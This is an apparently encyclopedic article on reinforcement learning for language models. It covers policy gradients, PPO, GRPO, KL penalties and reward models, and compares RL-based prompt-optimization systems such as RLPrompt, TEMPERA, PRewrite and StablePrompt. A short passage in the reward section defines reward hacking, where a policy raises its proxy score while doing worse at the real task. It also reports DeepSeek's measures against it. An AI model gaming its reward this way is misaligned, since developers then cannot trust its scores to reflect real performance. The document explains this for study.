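# Reinforcement learning with free-form language actions: exploration, stability and reward hacking

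## Text generation as a reinforcement learning problem

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A large language model, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT, acts by writing. Its developers can restrict it to a few words, a list of valid commands or small edits to an existing text, or they can allow any wording, which makes each text a free-form action. Chat assistants are trained with free-form actions, as are models that reason at length about mathematics, agents that type commands into other software, and models that write instructions for other models.

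Reinforcement learning was first used on large language models at scale in 2022, when OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, to match human preferences. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* that a model could learn long mathematical reasoning from little more than a check on its final answers.

Letting a model choose its wording freely seems to widen the search for good text, but it also leaves more room for bad text that scores well. The size of each effect depends on what counts as a choice, which researchers define in several ways.

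### Writing as a series of decisions

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, draws one and appends it to the text. The standard description of such a loop in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, in which an agent in some state takes an action that leads to a new state and perhaps a reward. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, describe text generation in these terms. The state is the prompt $x$ plus the tokens so far, $s_t = (x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. The transition only appends that token, so the only randomness is in drawing the token. The episode ends when the model emits a special end-of-text token or hits a length limit.

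The policy is the model itself, treated as a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ over what to write next, where $\theta$ denotes the network weights that training adjusts. A rollout is one complete output sampled from the policy. The reward is a single number, usually zero until the text is finished. For example, if the prompt asks for 17 × 24, a rollout that ends in 408 gets a reward of 1 and one that ends in 398 gets 0. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the successful rollout. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) compares the model to a writer who adds one word at a time and is judged only when the page is done.

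### Tokens, whole texts and turns

Nothing forces the token to be the unit of action. The probability of a whole text $y$ is the product of its token probabilities,

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

so the entire text can equally count as one action that the model takes in reply to the prompt. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argued for this view in training on human preferences, where the score applies only to full texts and partial texts have no true reward of their own. Dropping partial texts from the formulation cost them no performance. The choice is partly bookkeeping. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, and if every token carries the same final reward, the token view and the whole-text view give the same update. They diverge once an algorithm gives different tokens different credit, or limits how far each token's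 probability may move.

In a dialogue or a game, the natural unit of action lies between a single token and the whole interaction. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses TextWorld, a text adventure, as its example. The model types "go south", and the game does nothing until the command is complete. The command is therefore one action, and its reward is assigned to the token that ends it. *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also treats an entire tool call as one action. *ArCHer* (2024) uses both the command and token levels, with a learning algorithm for each running in parallel. The upper algorithm treats the shopping-site command "search[queen-sized bed, black]" as a single step, while the lower one treats it as a series of separate actions that begins "search", "[", "queen".

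Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, puts the answer to a school-level mathematics problem at around 500 tokens and the answer to a hard competition problem at 10,000 to 30,000 or more. In one software-repair set-up, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. Such an episode contains one action, about 64 or as many as 131,000, depending on whether an action is defined as the whole episode, a turn or a token. A single score at the end gives very little information about which actions mattered. If the model calls the wrong tool at turn 3 and does everything else correctly, an algorithm that spreads the final score evenly penalises the good turns as much as the bad one.

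### How many texts there are

T5 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, GPT-2 and GPT-3 have about 50,000, and Llama 3 has 128,000. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows $50{,}000^5$, or about $3 \times 10^{23}$, different five-token prompts.

An edit menu is far smaller. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *TEMPERA*, trained a policy to improve instructions for another model by changing an existing instruction phrase by phrase. For an instruction of $l$ phrases, the policy can swap any two, add a phrase or delete one. That makes

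$$\frac{l(l-1)}{2} + 2l$$

possible edits. Six phrases give 15 swaps, 6 additions and 6 deletions, 27 in all. If the menu stays at that size, eight rounds of editing allow at most $27^8$ sequences, about $3 \times 10^{11}$. The number of distinct instructions is lower still, because swapping two phrases and then swapping them back leaves the text as it was.

| What the policy chooses | Options per step | Steps | Possible sequences |
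|---|---|---|---|
| An edit to a six-phrase instruction | 27 | 8 | about $3 \times 10^{11}$ |
| A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 | 50,000 | 5 | about $3 \times 10^{23}$ |
| A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 | 128,000 | 20 | about $10^{102}$ |

Five free tokens thus offer about a trillion times as many possibilities as eight edits, and a single sentence of free text offers far more than either. In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, Ramamurthy, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2022) hypothesised that the size of the action space was a core cause of unstable training, and built an algorithm that blocks the less likely tokens at each step. Two years later, Ahmadian and colleagues argued that earlier failures came from policies with random or weak starting weights. A well-trained language model already puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens at each step,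 so in practice it samples from only a small part of the space.

### Allowed, reachable and tried

That reply turns on an ambiguity in the word "wide", which can refer to three different sets of texts.

The allowed texts are those the policy could produce at all. A model that draws from its full vocabulary gives every token a probability above zero, so it allows every text up to its length limit. The allowed set shrinks only if the software cuts off unlikely tokens or blocks those that would break a required format, or if the policy picks from a menu. "Token" and "free-form" methods are therefore the same kind of method, since both draw tokens from a vocabulary, but they differ in how long the text may be and which language model proposes it. For example, a small network that picks five tokens for a prompt will mostly produce strings that a capable model asked to rewrite the prompt would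 almost never produce. The capable model's rewrites are just as unlikely to come from the small network.

In practice, a model can reach only the texts it has a real chance of generating. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the branching factor, the average number of plausible next tokens. Training models to follow instructions and match human preferences cut it by a factor of two to five overall, and sometimes from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. Over five tokens, a branching factor of 12 gives about 250,000 plausible strings and one of 1.2 gives between two and three, although a vocabulary of 50,000 allows $3 \times 10^{23}$ possible strings in both cases.

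The texts that a model tries during training are called rollouts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first model in *DeepSeek-R1*, wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers in total. The run went through its questions only 1.6 times, so each question received about 26 attempts on average.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, connect the reachable to the tried. If a model solves a question with probability $s$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in $n$ independent attempts is

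$$1 - (1 - s)^n.$$

If the success rate is one in ten thousand, 26 attempts have about a 0.3% chance of finding a correct answer, and 8,192 attempts have about a 56% chance. A run with a normal budget is therefore unlikely to find a solution that the policy allows but almost never writes. Removing a fixed menu of actions expands what the policy allows, a different starting model or prompt changes what it can reach, and more rollouts increase what it tries. The claim that free-form actions widen the search is ambiguous unless it is clear which of these three is meant.

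### How scores change the policy

Most training of this kind rests on the policy gradient. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give its usual form, an average over the $N$ sampled actions in a batch. With $p_t(\theta)$ for the probability that the policy with weights $\theta$ gives to the action taken at step $t$, it reads

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \hat A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log p_t(\theta).$$

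The advantage $\hat A_t$ measures how much better an action turned out than expected, and the formula adjusts the weights to make better-than-expected actions more likely and worse-than-expected ones less likely. It uses only sampled actions, so even a very good answer has no effect on the update if it didn't appear in any rollout.

One batch of rollouts can mislead, and several updates on the same batch can push the policy too far. Schulman and colleagues therefore proposed proximal policy optimization (PPO), which compares each action's new probability with its probability under $\theta_{\text{old}}$, the weights that produced the batch:

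$$r_t = \frac{p_t(\theta)}{p_t(\theta_{\text{old}})}, \qquad L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \min\left(r_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(r_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\hat A_t\right).$$

An update gains nothing from changing an action's probability by more than a set fraction $\varepsilon$ of its old value. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, raising a good token's probability from 0.10 brings no further gain above 0.12. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, training averaged 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 without any limit.

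Results from robots are a poor guide to how PPO's clipping of the probability ratio affects language models. When Ahmadian and colleagues trained on human preferences, clipping took effect less than 5% of the time, and removing it made no meaningful difference. Plain policy gradients beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate. The clipping range does seem to matter in long reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* calls it crucial and used $\varepsilon = 10$ in its first stage. A probability ratio cannot fall below zero, so a value that large leaves only the upper limit, which is 11. Algorithms may also compute the ratio over a whole text instead of each token, which affects stability.

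PPO normally needs a second network, the critic, to predict the expected reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, dispenses with it. For each question it samples a group of outputs with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ and sets

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)},$$

which grades each answer against the other answers to the same question. If 4 of 16 answers are right and rewards are 1 or 0, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. A single right answer among 16 gets 3.9, a much stronger push. If all 16 are wrong, no answer stands out from the mean and the question teaches the model nothing.

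Two further quantities describe how the policy's spread changes. The entropy at a given step is

$$\mathcal{H}_t = -\sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t) \log \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t),$$

with the sum running over the vocabulary; it is low when the policy is nearly certain of the next token and high when many tokens are in play. Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1.39, and the exponential of that number returns 4. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) averages the figure over whole responses to track how much a policy explores. In a run that *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes, a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, roughly from 1.2 effective choices per token to 1.07. Very high entropy is no better, since the text becomes incoherent. Some developers add a bonus for entropy to the objective, though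 varied tokens do not guarantee varied answers: Wu and colleagues found models whose token entropy rose while their final answers became more alike.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty guards against drift. It compares the policy with a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, often the model as it stood before training:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

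The penalty subtracts from a text's reward $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the text's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. Averaged over the policy's own texts, this logarithm is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Small shifts add up over a long text. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the logarithm is about 10. At $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is then about 1, enough to cancel a reward of 1, while at the 0.001 that DeepSeek used it is about 0.01. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty never kept the model close to its original wording for long. PPO's limit restrains each update relative to the previous policy, but many small updates can still take the model far from where it began.

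### Where the reward comes from

All these formulas take the reward as given. For helpfulness or style no program can compute it, so developers train a reward model on human or machine judgments. Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns scores for which

$$P(y_+ \text{ preferred to } y_-) = \sigma\left(r(x,y_+) - r(x,y_-)\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the approach to problems whose goals are hard to specify, and notes that the resulting rewards are noisy stand-ins for the true objective. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness model on 66,000 such pairs. A language model can also grade answers directly, without separate training for the job.

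A verifiable reward comes from a programmatic check. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, one rule compared the final answer with the known solution or ran the code against test cases, and another checked that the reasoning was between the required tags. Neither rule checked the content of the reasoning. Agent training often combines the two sources of reward. *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* mainly rewards verified task completion, but adds terms for things such as following style guides or using particular tools. Rewards can also be given before the end of an episode. In *TEMPERA*, the reward for each edit to the prompt is the resulting change in the task model's score, so the rewards sum to the difference between the final and initial prompts' scores.

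Both kinds of reward are proxies for what the designers want. A policy can raise its proxy score while doing worse at the real task, which is called reward hacking. DeepSeek judged learned reward models more vulnerable to this and did not use them to reward reasoning. It later added preference scores for general helpfulness, but only for the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because it had found that using them for longer could lead to hacking.

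## Searching for prompts by tokens, edits or free rewriting

The wording of an instruction can change a language model's accuracy by tens of percentage points, and people often cannot predict which wording will work. Between 2022 and 2024, several research groups used reinforcement learning to automate the search for effective instructions. In their systems, one model, the prompt writer, produces an instruction. A second model with fixed weights, the task model, follows it on a set of questions, and the quality of the answers determines the prompt writer's reward.

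The claim that free-form actions widen the search grew out of four such systems. RLPrompt limited prompts to two or five tokens, and TEMPERA chose from a fixed set of edits. PRewrite and StablePrompt let a large language model write any instruction. *PRewrite* (Kong, Amba Hombaiah and colleagues, 2024) presents its method as allowing "unconstrained exploration" and warns that TEMPERA's small action space might hinder exploration. *StablePrompt* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2024) argues that short prompts and fixed sets of edits lower performance by restricting the search. All four systems ran on models that are now several generations old, so their scores are only of historical interest.

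| System | What the writer chooses | Writer | Task model in the main test | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLPrompt | 2 or 5 tokens | distilGPT-2 with a small trained layer | RoBERTa-large | 16 per class |
| TEMPERA | Edits to an existing prompt | A small attention network | RoBERTa-large | 16 per class |
| PRewrite | Any instruction | PaLM 2-S | PaLM 2-S | 6,725 to 108,000 |
| StablePrompt | Any instruction up to 150 tokens | Gemma-7B | Gemma-7B | 16 per class |

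### Free text without training

A language model can write free-form prompts without any reinforcement learning, so sampling prompts from a model whose weights stay fixed is a natural baseline. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known version, Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE). APE shows a language model a few pairs of inputs and correct outputs and asks what instruction would connect them. It samples about 50 candidate instructions, tests each on some training examples, drops the weak ones, tests the rest on more examples and keeps the best.

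APE's instructions matched or beat human ones on all 24 small language tasks, such as forming plurals or finding rhymes. The average score over the middle half of the tasks was 0.810, against 0.749 for the human instructions. Sampling more instructions helped, with diminishing returns, and 64 samples were enough to reach the human level. Zhou and colleagues also had the model generate variations on its best candidates, but this raised the top score only marginally.

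The quality of the candidates depended heavily on which model wrote them. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions proposed better ones, though smaller models still produced some good instructions if sampled often enough. Every model was allowed to produce the same texts, but some were more likely to produce good ones.

### A few tokens from a small network

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *RLPROMPT*, trained far less of the model that writes the prompts. They froze distilGPT-2, which has 82 million weights, and inserted a layer with 3.1 million trainable weights. The frozen model reads the prompt so far, the new layer adjusts the model's internal representation, and the original output layer turns the result into probabilities for the next token. The prompt is complete after two or five tokens. Once training ends, the user keeps the best prompt and discards the network.

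Most of their tests were classification tasks. To classify a review such as "food is delicious", the system adds the prompt after the review, followed by a blank. RoBERTa-large, a model with about 330 million weights, fills the blank with "great" or "terrible". The reward is the probability of the correct word minus that of its strongest rival, multiplied by 200 if the answer is right and by 180 if it is wrong. Probabilities of 0.6 for the correct word and 0.4 for the other earn a reward of 40, and the reverse earns −36. Deng and colleagues chose this design partly because using only the probability of the correct word as the reward could favour prompts that make one answer very likely whatever the review.

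Across seven tasks, five-token prompts averaged 75.8% accuracy, compared with 68.6% for prompts written by hand and 69.5% for fine-tuning RoBERTa-large on the same few examples. Two-token prompts averaged 74.4%. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the three extra tokens multiply the number of allowed prompts by more than $10^{14}$, but they added only 1.4 points, even with twice as many training steps. On another task, classifying questions by type, five-token prompts were less accurate than two-token prompts (57.6% against 60.5%).

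The search was also much narrower than the vocabulary suggests. In these classification runs, the writer sampled each token from only its 256 most likely tokens. Those 256 could change during training, but at any point they allowed about $10^{12}$ five-token prompts, compared with $3 \times 10^{23}$ for the full vocabulary. A run tried 16 prompts in each of 12,000 training steps, or 192,000 in total, including repeats.

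For classifying movie reviews, one well-chosen word worked nearly as well as a trained prompt. Deng and colleagues noticed that successful prompts often contained emphatic words, and they tested some of these by hand. "Absolutely" alone, which a search over single words could have found, gave 91.7% accuracy on SST-2, a standard set of positive and negative movie reviews. The trained five-token prompts averaged 92.5%.

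### Normalising the reward

RLPrompt also generated prompts for rewriting sentences, for example to turn a negative restaurant review into a positive one while keeping the rest of its content. The task model was a version of GPT-2, and the reward was the sum of a score for preserving content and a score for matching the new style. Some sentences need only one changed word, so almost any prompt does well on them, while others earn low rewards whatever the prompt. The raw reward therefore depends partly on how easy the sentence is to rewrite.

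RLPrompt solved this by comparing each prompt only with other prompts for the same sentence. The writer samples a set of prompts for each sentence, and the system subtracts the set's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. GRPO later used the same formula for groups of answers. If four prompts earn 80, 82, 84 and 86 on an easy sentence and another four earn 20, 22, 24 and 26 on a hard one, both sets of rewards become about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Unlike GRPO, RLPrompt used soft Q-learning, a method that learns the value of each token.

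Without this step, training collapsed easily under the original settings. Deng and colleagues then adjusted the reward scale by hand, which made the unnormalised runs much more stable. Across five random seeds, the normalised runs still reached higher rewards and varied less. The scale of the reward could therefore make training collapse even when actions were only five tokens long.

### Gibberish prompts and the cost of fluency

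Many of the trained prompts made no sense to people. One prompt for changing sentiment read "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". To measure how much performance would drop if prompts had to be readable, Deng and colleagues restricted the prompt-writing model at each step to the 20 most likely next tokens according to GPT-2. They changed nothing else in training, so the comparison directly tests the effect of a smaller action space.

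They measured readability by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step. The restriction cut the prompts' average perplexity from about 254,000 to 82. The first figure is larger than GPT-2's vocabulary, so the model gave these tokens less probability than a uniform random draw would have. With the restricted prompts, the rewritten sentences preserved much less of the original meaning (the content score fell from 72.1 to 52.4). Style and fluency rose slightly, but the combined score for all three fell from 61.4 to about 47.

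The result shows that an action space can be too small, but it does not show that good prompts must be gibberish. A much longer handwritten prompt, which presented the sentence and then introduced a more positive or negative rewrite, also scored 72.1 on content, and its combined score of 62.3 was slightly above the gibberish average. The restricted writer had to be fluent within five tokens, and it produced fragments such as "I love my life (", which convey a mood but don't indicate that the content should stay the same. Handwritten prompts did not always work well either, as two other readable instructions with much the same meaning had combined scores of only 50.5 and 47.4.

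The gibberish prompts often transferred to other models. Two-token prompts trained on RoBERTa-base scored 88.2% on SST-2 with that model and 89.9% with the larger RoBERTa-large. Prompts trained on the medium-sized GPT-2 scored 82.1% on that model and 90.5% on RoBERTa-large, a model of a different type. Transfer to smaller models was less reliable. Prompts trained on RoBERTa-large scored 90.7% on that model but 76.8% on a compressed version of RoBERTa. Deng and colleagues concluded that language models share some responses to prompts that do not follow human language patterns.

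### A menu of edits

TEMPERA starts from a readable prompt and improves it in eight rounds of editing. Besides the instruction edits described earlier, it can replace or reorder the worked examples in the prompt and change the answer words, such as from "positive" and "negative" to "great" and "terrible". Its policy is a small network that uses the task model's internal state to pick the next edit. Zhang and colleagues also gave the policy a record of its past edits, because otherwise it could get stuck making a change and undoing it.

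The full set of edits allows a wider search than its reputation suggests. With four examples drawn from a pool of 16, the paper's formula gives 58 possible swaps. A six-phrase instruction adds 27 edits, for a total of 85 options before counting changes to the answer words. Eight rounds give about $3 \times 10^{15}$ edit sequences, more than the $10^{12}$ prompts that RLPrompt's sampling rule allowed at any moment, though many sequences end in the same prompt.

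On RoBERTa-large, TEMPERA beat RLPrompt on four of five tasks and led by an average of 2.8 points across all five. It reached 91.9% on SST-2, against 90.1%, and 85.5% on AG News, a set of news articles in four categories, against 77.2%. But the RLPrompt scores in that comparison are close to the ones Deng and colleagues reported for two-token prompts. Their five-token prompts reached 92.5% on SST-2 and 80.2% on AG News, and against those TEMPERA's average lead shrinks to 0.9 points. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence than it first seems against the idea that a wider action space finds better prompts.

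TEMPERA's prompts also contain information that would not fit in five tokens. They include worked examples from a separate pool, and the policy edits the prompt for each input. When Zhang and colleagues used one prompt for all inputs instead, accuracy on AG News fell by 3 points. Removing the option to edit the instruction itself lowered accuracy by only 0.5 points on SST-2, 0.2 on another set of movie reviews and 1.2 on AG News. Most of the benefit of editing seems to have come from the content it added to the prompt and from adapting the prompt to each input.

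### Free rewriting with a stronger model

PRewrite uses PaLM 2-S, a smaller version of Google's 2023 language model, as its writer. The writer receives an initial instruction and a general request to rephrase it or add helpful requirements. The task model uses the rewritten instruction to answer training questions, a program checks the answers against the known ones, and PPO with a KL penalty updates the writer. After training, the user can take the writer's most likely prompt or sample ten and keep the one that scores best on validation questions.

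Kong and colleagues compared PRewrite's results with published scores for RLPrompt and TEMPERA. PRewrite used PaLM 2-S as the task model, while the older systems used RoBERTa-large.

| System | Task model | SST-2 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLPrompt | RoBERTa-large | 90.1 | 77.2 |
| TEMPERA, one prompt for all inputs | RoBERTa-large | 92.0 | 81.3 |
| TEMPERA, edited for each input | RoBERTa-large | 91.9 | 85.5 |
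| Initial prompt, no training | PaLM 2-S | 96.3 | 76.9 |
| PRewrite, best of ten prompts | PaLM 2-S | 96.6 | 85.2 |

On SST-2, the untrained prompt scored 4.3 points higher than TEMPERA, and reinforcement learning added only 0.3. Kong and colleagues acknowledged that the smaller task model could largely explain the older systems' lower scores. Their comparison included only the version of TEMPERA that uses one prompt for all inputs. The version that edits the prompt for each input scored slightly higher than PRewrite on AG News, despite using a much weaker task model.

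PRewrite also trained on far more data than TEMPERA, 108,000 news articles compared with 64. With 512 articles per category, TEMPERA reached 88.6%. The comparison doesn't support the claim that free rewriting explores better. It doesn't prove that editing is better either, because the task models still differ and only TEMPERA adapts to each input.

The final prompts suggest that the writer often stayed close to the initial ones. For AG News, it changed an instruction that began "Given a news article, categorize it" into one that began "Classify a news article", and dropped the numbers from the list of categories. This raised accuracy from 76.9% to 84.5%. For SST-2, it cut a long instruction down to "sentiment classification". It made a larger change for Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, where it replaced "Answer the question" with a prompt that set a limit of 15 words and included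 an example. Exact matches rose from 24.1% to 30.2%. TEMPERA's phrase edits could not have made this change, because they only rearrange, repeat or remove text already in the prompt.

The choice of reward mattered at least as much as the freedom to write. Kong and colleagues compared rewards while keeping the writer, the task model and the range of allowed prompts the same. When they rewarded prompts for the probability that the task model gave to the correct text, measured by perplexity, exact matches on Natural Questions fell to 12.7%, about half the score of the untrained prompt. Rewarding a combination of perplexity and word overlap with the correct answer gave the best result, 32.3%.

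The paper's most useful comparison used the larger PaLM 2-L as the task model for every method. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, PRewrite reached 83.8%, APE 77.9% and Promptbreeder 83.9%. PRewrite's reinforcement learning therefore essentially tied with Promptbreeder, which repeatedly mutates and selects prompts without training the writer. All three methods search through free text, so the comparison doesn't show whether free text works better than tokens or edits.

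### A free writer with an anchor

In StablePrompt, a language model with about 7 billion parameters writes prompts of up to 150 tokens. Much as in APE, it sees a few inputs with their correct outputs and completes a text with the instruction that would produce those outputs. Each training step scores four prompts. The reward is mostly the task model's accuracy, plus a small term for its margin of confidence in the correct answer, which distinguishes between prompts with equal accuracy.

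The system's main novelty is a reference model that can move. A penalty on distance from the previous version lets the writer drift, while a penalty on distance from the original model may rule out good prompts far from the starting point. Kwon and colleagues used the penalty

$$P = \text{KL}\left(\pi_{t} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{anchor}}\right),$$

where $\pi_t$ is the current writer and $\pi_{\text{anchor}}$ is a saved copy. At the start the anchor is the untrained writer, and every five steps the system compares the two. If the writer's performance exceeds the anchor's by more than a set threshold, the writer becomes the new anchor. If it falls short by more than a second threshold, the system discards the recent training and restores the writer from the anchor. Otherwise, training continues with the old anchor.

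The paper lists these thresholds as 0.05% and 0.1%. For a task with two possible answers, the validation set had only 32 examples, so one answer changes accuracy by about 3 percentage points. If the thresholds apply to that accuracy, one more correct answer is enough to move the anchor, and one fewer is enough to undo the recent training.

Kwon and colleagues tested all three penalties on six classification tasks, with Gemma-7B as both writer and task model. Average accuracy, recomputed from the task scores, was 73.9% with the previous version as the reference, 75.0% with the original model and 76.4% with the anchor. The anchor was best on four tasks, and the other two references were best on one each. The anchor's average advantage is small compared with the variation between runs, which reached 9 points on one task under the first penalty.

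The paper also compared StablePrompt with other prompt-writing methods on Gemma-7B and, in an appendix, on RoBERTa-large. Five of the six tasks were the same for both models.

| Method | What it produces | Average on Gemma-7B | Average on RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLPrompt | A few tokens | 61.3 | 54.6 |
| Manual prompt | Text written by a person | 65.2 | 58.2 |
| APE | Free text, no training | 70.1 | 62.1 |
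| TEMPERA | Edits for each input | not tested | 66.5 |
| StablePrompt | Free text, with training | 76.4 | 67.8 |

In the Gemma-7B column, both free-text methods beat RLPrompt by a wide margin, but RLPrompt's writer was GPT2-XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights. The layer RLPrompt trains grows with the size of the writer and required too much computation with Gemma-7B. APE's lead of almost 9 points over RLPrompt could therefore come from the free text, the stronger writer or both.

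APE and StablePrompt are a closer match. Both write free text, and Kwon and colleagues let APE generate as many prompts as StablePrompt produced during training. The 6-point difference between them is therefore evidence for reinforcement learning, not for a larger action space. Some of the difference may also come from how the researchers picked the final prompt. For StablePrompt, they tested the five prompts with the highest rewards and reported the best result, which favours lucky test scores. Work on later systems such as RLPE and GEPA gives more direct evidence on whether training beats search.

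On RoBERTa-large, StablePrompt beat TEMPERA by only 1.2 points on average, leading on four tasks and trailing on two. In this test, StablePrompt wrote its prompts with Mistral-7B, whose vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows around $10^{676}$ prompts of 150 tokens, while TEMPERA used a three-layer policy network to choose from a few dozen edits. TEMPERA had the advantage of adapting its prompts to each input. When Kwon and colleagues let StablePrompt do the same, its accuracy on a set of science questions rose from 72.2% to 78.7%.

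RLPrompt's low average on RoBERTa-large comes mostly from the four tasks that require comparing two texts, where it did no better than guessing. These tasks account for nearly all of its 13-point gap with StablePrompt. On the two sets of movie reviews, RLPrompt scored 90.1% and 86.7%, within 3 points of StablePrompt. One of the four low scores, 33.3% with no variation between runs on a task with two possible answers, looks more like a failed run or a labelling error than a real measurement. If the other scores are sound, a few tokens can prompt the model for a sentiment but may be too few to explain what relation to look for between two sentences. Methods that choose from a fixed set of edits avoid this problem by starting from a full instruction.

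### The same freedom with different writers

The size of the allowed set isn't decisive, because models with the same freedom to write prompts can get very different results. Kwon and colleagues ran APE with several prompt-writing models for the same task model, a version of GPT-3.5. Recomputed averages over six tasks were 51.6% for GLM-130B, 86.0% for OPT-175B and 87.6% for GPT-3.5 itself. When the task was to return the second letter of a word, GLM's instructions gave 3.3% accuracy and OPT's gave 100%, although both models could in principle have written the same instruction.

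Stronger evidence comes from *Learning to Rewrite Prompts for Personalized Text Generation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), written by several of the researchers who later built PRewrite. The study used a fixed PaLM 2 model to finish emails, book reviews and Reddit comments in a particular user's voice. The prompt contained a summary of the user's past writing, a list of keywords and a description of the user's style. The prompt writer, T5-11B, could rewrite these parts with any tokens in its vocabulary. Its reward was BLEU, which measures overlap between the generated text and what the user had actually written.

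They trained the writer in three ways. The first used only supervised learning. A program shuffled and deleted parts of each prompt, tested up to 65 versions, and gave the writer the best one as a model answer. The second used only reinforcement learning with PPO, and the third used supervised learning followed by reinforcement learning.

| Prompt | Emails | Book reviews | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
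| Original | 9.59 | 5.00 | 13.13 |
| Supervised learning only | 9.87 | 5.14 | 13.22 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 8.62 | 3.53 | 9.62 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 13.18 | 13.07 | 20.59 |

Reinforcement learning alone made the prompts worse than no training at all. The prompt-writing model produced repeated words and leftover placeholder symbols from T5's original training, and Li and colleagues concluded that the action space was too large to search efficiently. After the supervised stage, the same algorithm with the same vocabulary and reward gave by far the best results. For that stage, testing four versions of each prompt worked about as well as testing 65. Using a larger prompt-writing model also helped, raising BLEU on Reddit from 17.11 with 770 million weights to 20.59 with 11 billion.

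Part of this gain came from words that were not in any edit menu. Roughly half the words in the final prompts were new, such as "baseball" for a review of a baseball book. For emails, the writer replaced nearly every style description with one sentence that called the author thorough. Inserting this sentence by hand and dropping the summary raised BLEU from 9.59 to 12.14, about 70% of the full improvement.

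For book reviews, by contrast, deletion alone achieved most of the improvement from training. Li and colleagues noticed that the trained writer always removed the summary and the style description, so they removed both by hand and kept the original keywords. BLEU rose from 5.00 to 12.09, which is 88% of the improvement from training. If the writer had chosen from a fixed set of edits that included deleting each of these sections, this change would have been available from the first step.

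### What a controlled test would hold fixed

To isolate the effect of free-form actions, an experiment would have to vary only the set of prompts the writer may produce. Every method would use the same task model, writer, starting prompt, training examples, reward, number of scored prompts, maximum prompt length and rule for picking the final prompt. The methods would also have to match in whether they can include worked examples and whether they can adapt the prompt to each input. None of the four papers compared free-form writing with tokens or edits in this way.

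One practical design would use the same language model to write prompts under three conditions. In the first, it can write any instruction. In the second, software lists the prompts that one edit could produce, and the model chooses among them according to its own probabilities. In the third, the model writes token by token, using only words from a fixed list. Because all three conditions start with the same model, differences in results could not come from one having a better writer. Sampling from the model without further training, as APE does, would show how much of any gain required reinforcement learning.

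The experimenters would also need to record how many distinct prompts each condition tried and how far they were from the starting prompt. If the free writer scored higher while trying the same few rephrasings, its advantage would come from better wording, not a wider search. Such a test would have been practical even at the time. StablePrompt needed two to three hours on one GPU for each classification task, so three conditions, six tasks and three random seeds would have taken up to about 160 hours.

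## Prompt writers trained with reinforcement learning against search without training

PRewrite and StablePrompt train the model that writes the prompts, while search methods such as APE leave its weights unchanged. Both approaches can use any wording, so a difference in their results must come from which prompts the writer is likely to produce, how many it tries and what it learns from the failures.

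### Search that reads the failures

APE discards prompts that fail. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) argued in *GEPA* that a failure holds much more information than its score. If the task model writes code that doesn't compile, for example, the reward is 0, but the error message identifies the faulty line. A policy gradient uses only the 0, while GEPA passes the message to a language model and has it write better instructions.

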